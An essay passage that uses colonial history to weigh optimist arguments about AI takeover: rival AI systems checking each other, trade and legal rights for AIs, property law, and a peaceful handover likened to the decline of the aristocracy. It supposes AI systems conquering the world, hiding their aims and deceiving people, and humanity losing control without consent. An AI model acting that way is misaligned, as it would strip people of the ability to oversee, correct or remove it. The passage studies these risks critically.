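### Rival systems, trade and law

One reply from optimists about AI is that many AI systems, with different makers and aims, will keep each other in check as rival companies or states do. Colonised peoples did sometimes benefit from such rivalry. British interest in the Congo, for example, gave the Kuba some protection.

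The European powers competed fiercely with each other while dividing up most of Africa. War between them drove Germany out of Namibia in 1915, and South Africa then ruled the territory for 75 years. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems could likewise conquer the world while competing with each other. Rivalry seems to help the weaker party mainly when one of the rivals gains something by protecting it. Humans would therefore need allies among the AI systems, and having many systems would not guarantee any.

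Another reply is that AI systems would do better to trade with people than fight them. *Consider granting AIs freedom* argues that AI systems with legal rights would have less reason to hide their aims or deceive people. They could negotiate openly, and both sides would gain from trade. Some optimists add that any AI system will itself become obsolete one day, so it has an interest in laws that protect the property of those who can no longer compete.

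Trade can benefit both sides and still leave one without enough to live on. Suppose a family can afford 500 dollars a year to rent a field that feeds it, and an AI company will pay 5,000 to cover the field with solar panels. The landlord chooses the company, total output rises, and the family goes hungry. Sen described this kind of hunger in Bengal. If the family owned the field, it could collect the 5,000 dollars and buy its food.

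Ownership therefore matters more than trade itself, and the colonial record on ownership is mixed. The law protected cocoa farmers on the Gold Coast, but Leopold used it to take the Congo's forests. The Treaty of Waitangi gave the Māori some protection, though they still lost most of their land. Cortés's successors broke his treaties with the local peoples who had helped him win.

Optimists can fairly answer that colonisers arrived with their own legal systems, whereas AI systems would begin inside human law and learn from human writing. This difference might make AI systems more likely to respect human property, but rulers can respect property among themselves without extending the same respect to their subjects. Tasmania is a hard case for anyone who relies on property law, because the British settlers there had a developed law of property and the Aboriginal Tasmanians still came close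 to destruction. Filan (2026) discusses the case in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* with a guest from Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories.

### Whether a peaceful loss of control would be bad

Some optimists accept that humans will probably lose control but deny that this must be bad. They argue that if AI systems can think and have interests, people might regard them as successors, as parents regard their children. On this view, what matters is that the change happens peacefully and lawfully. They compare humanity with the European aristocracy during the industrial revolution. Aristocrats lost most of their power over a century or two, yet many stayed rich and some came to welcome the change.

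This is a different reference class from colonial rule, and it has some advantages as a comparison for AI, since it requires no invasion and the newcomers come from within the same society. It is also compatible with Greaves's definition of an existential catastrophe, which counts intelligent, sentient successors as part of humanity. If AI systems were sentient and their lives went well, human decline might leave most of the future's value intact. Colonial history provides no evidence about whether they would be sentient.

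The comparison with aristocrats leaves out how they lost power. In Britain they gave it up in stages, through laws they debated in parliament, to voters who became their fellow citizens. Living humans would have interests whatever became of their successors, and many might not agree to hand over control. In Ypi's terms, a people that lost its say without agreeing to the change would have suffered a wrong even if there was no violence. It might live as well as the cocoa farmers of the Gold Coast did, but like them it would be unable to remove its rulers.
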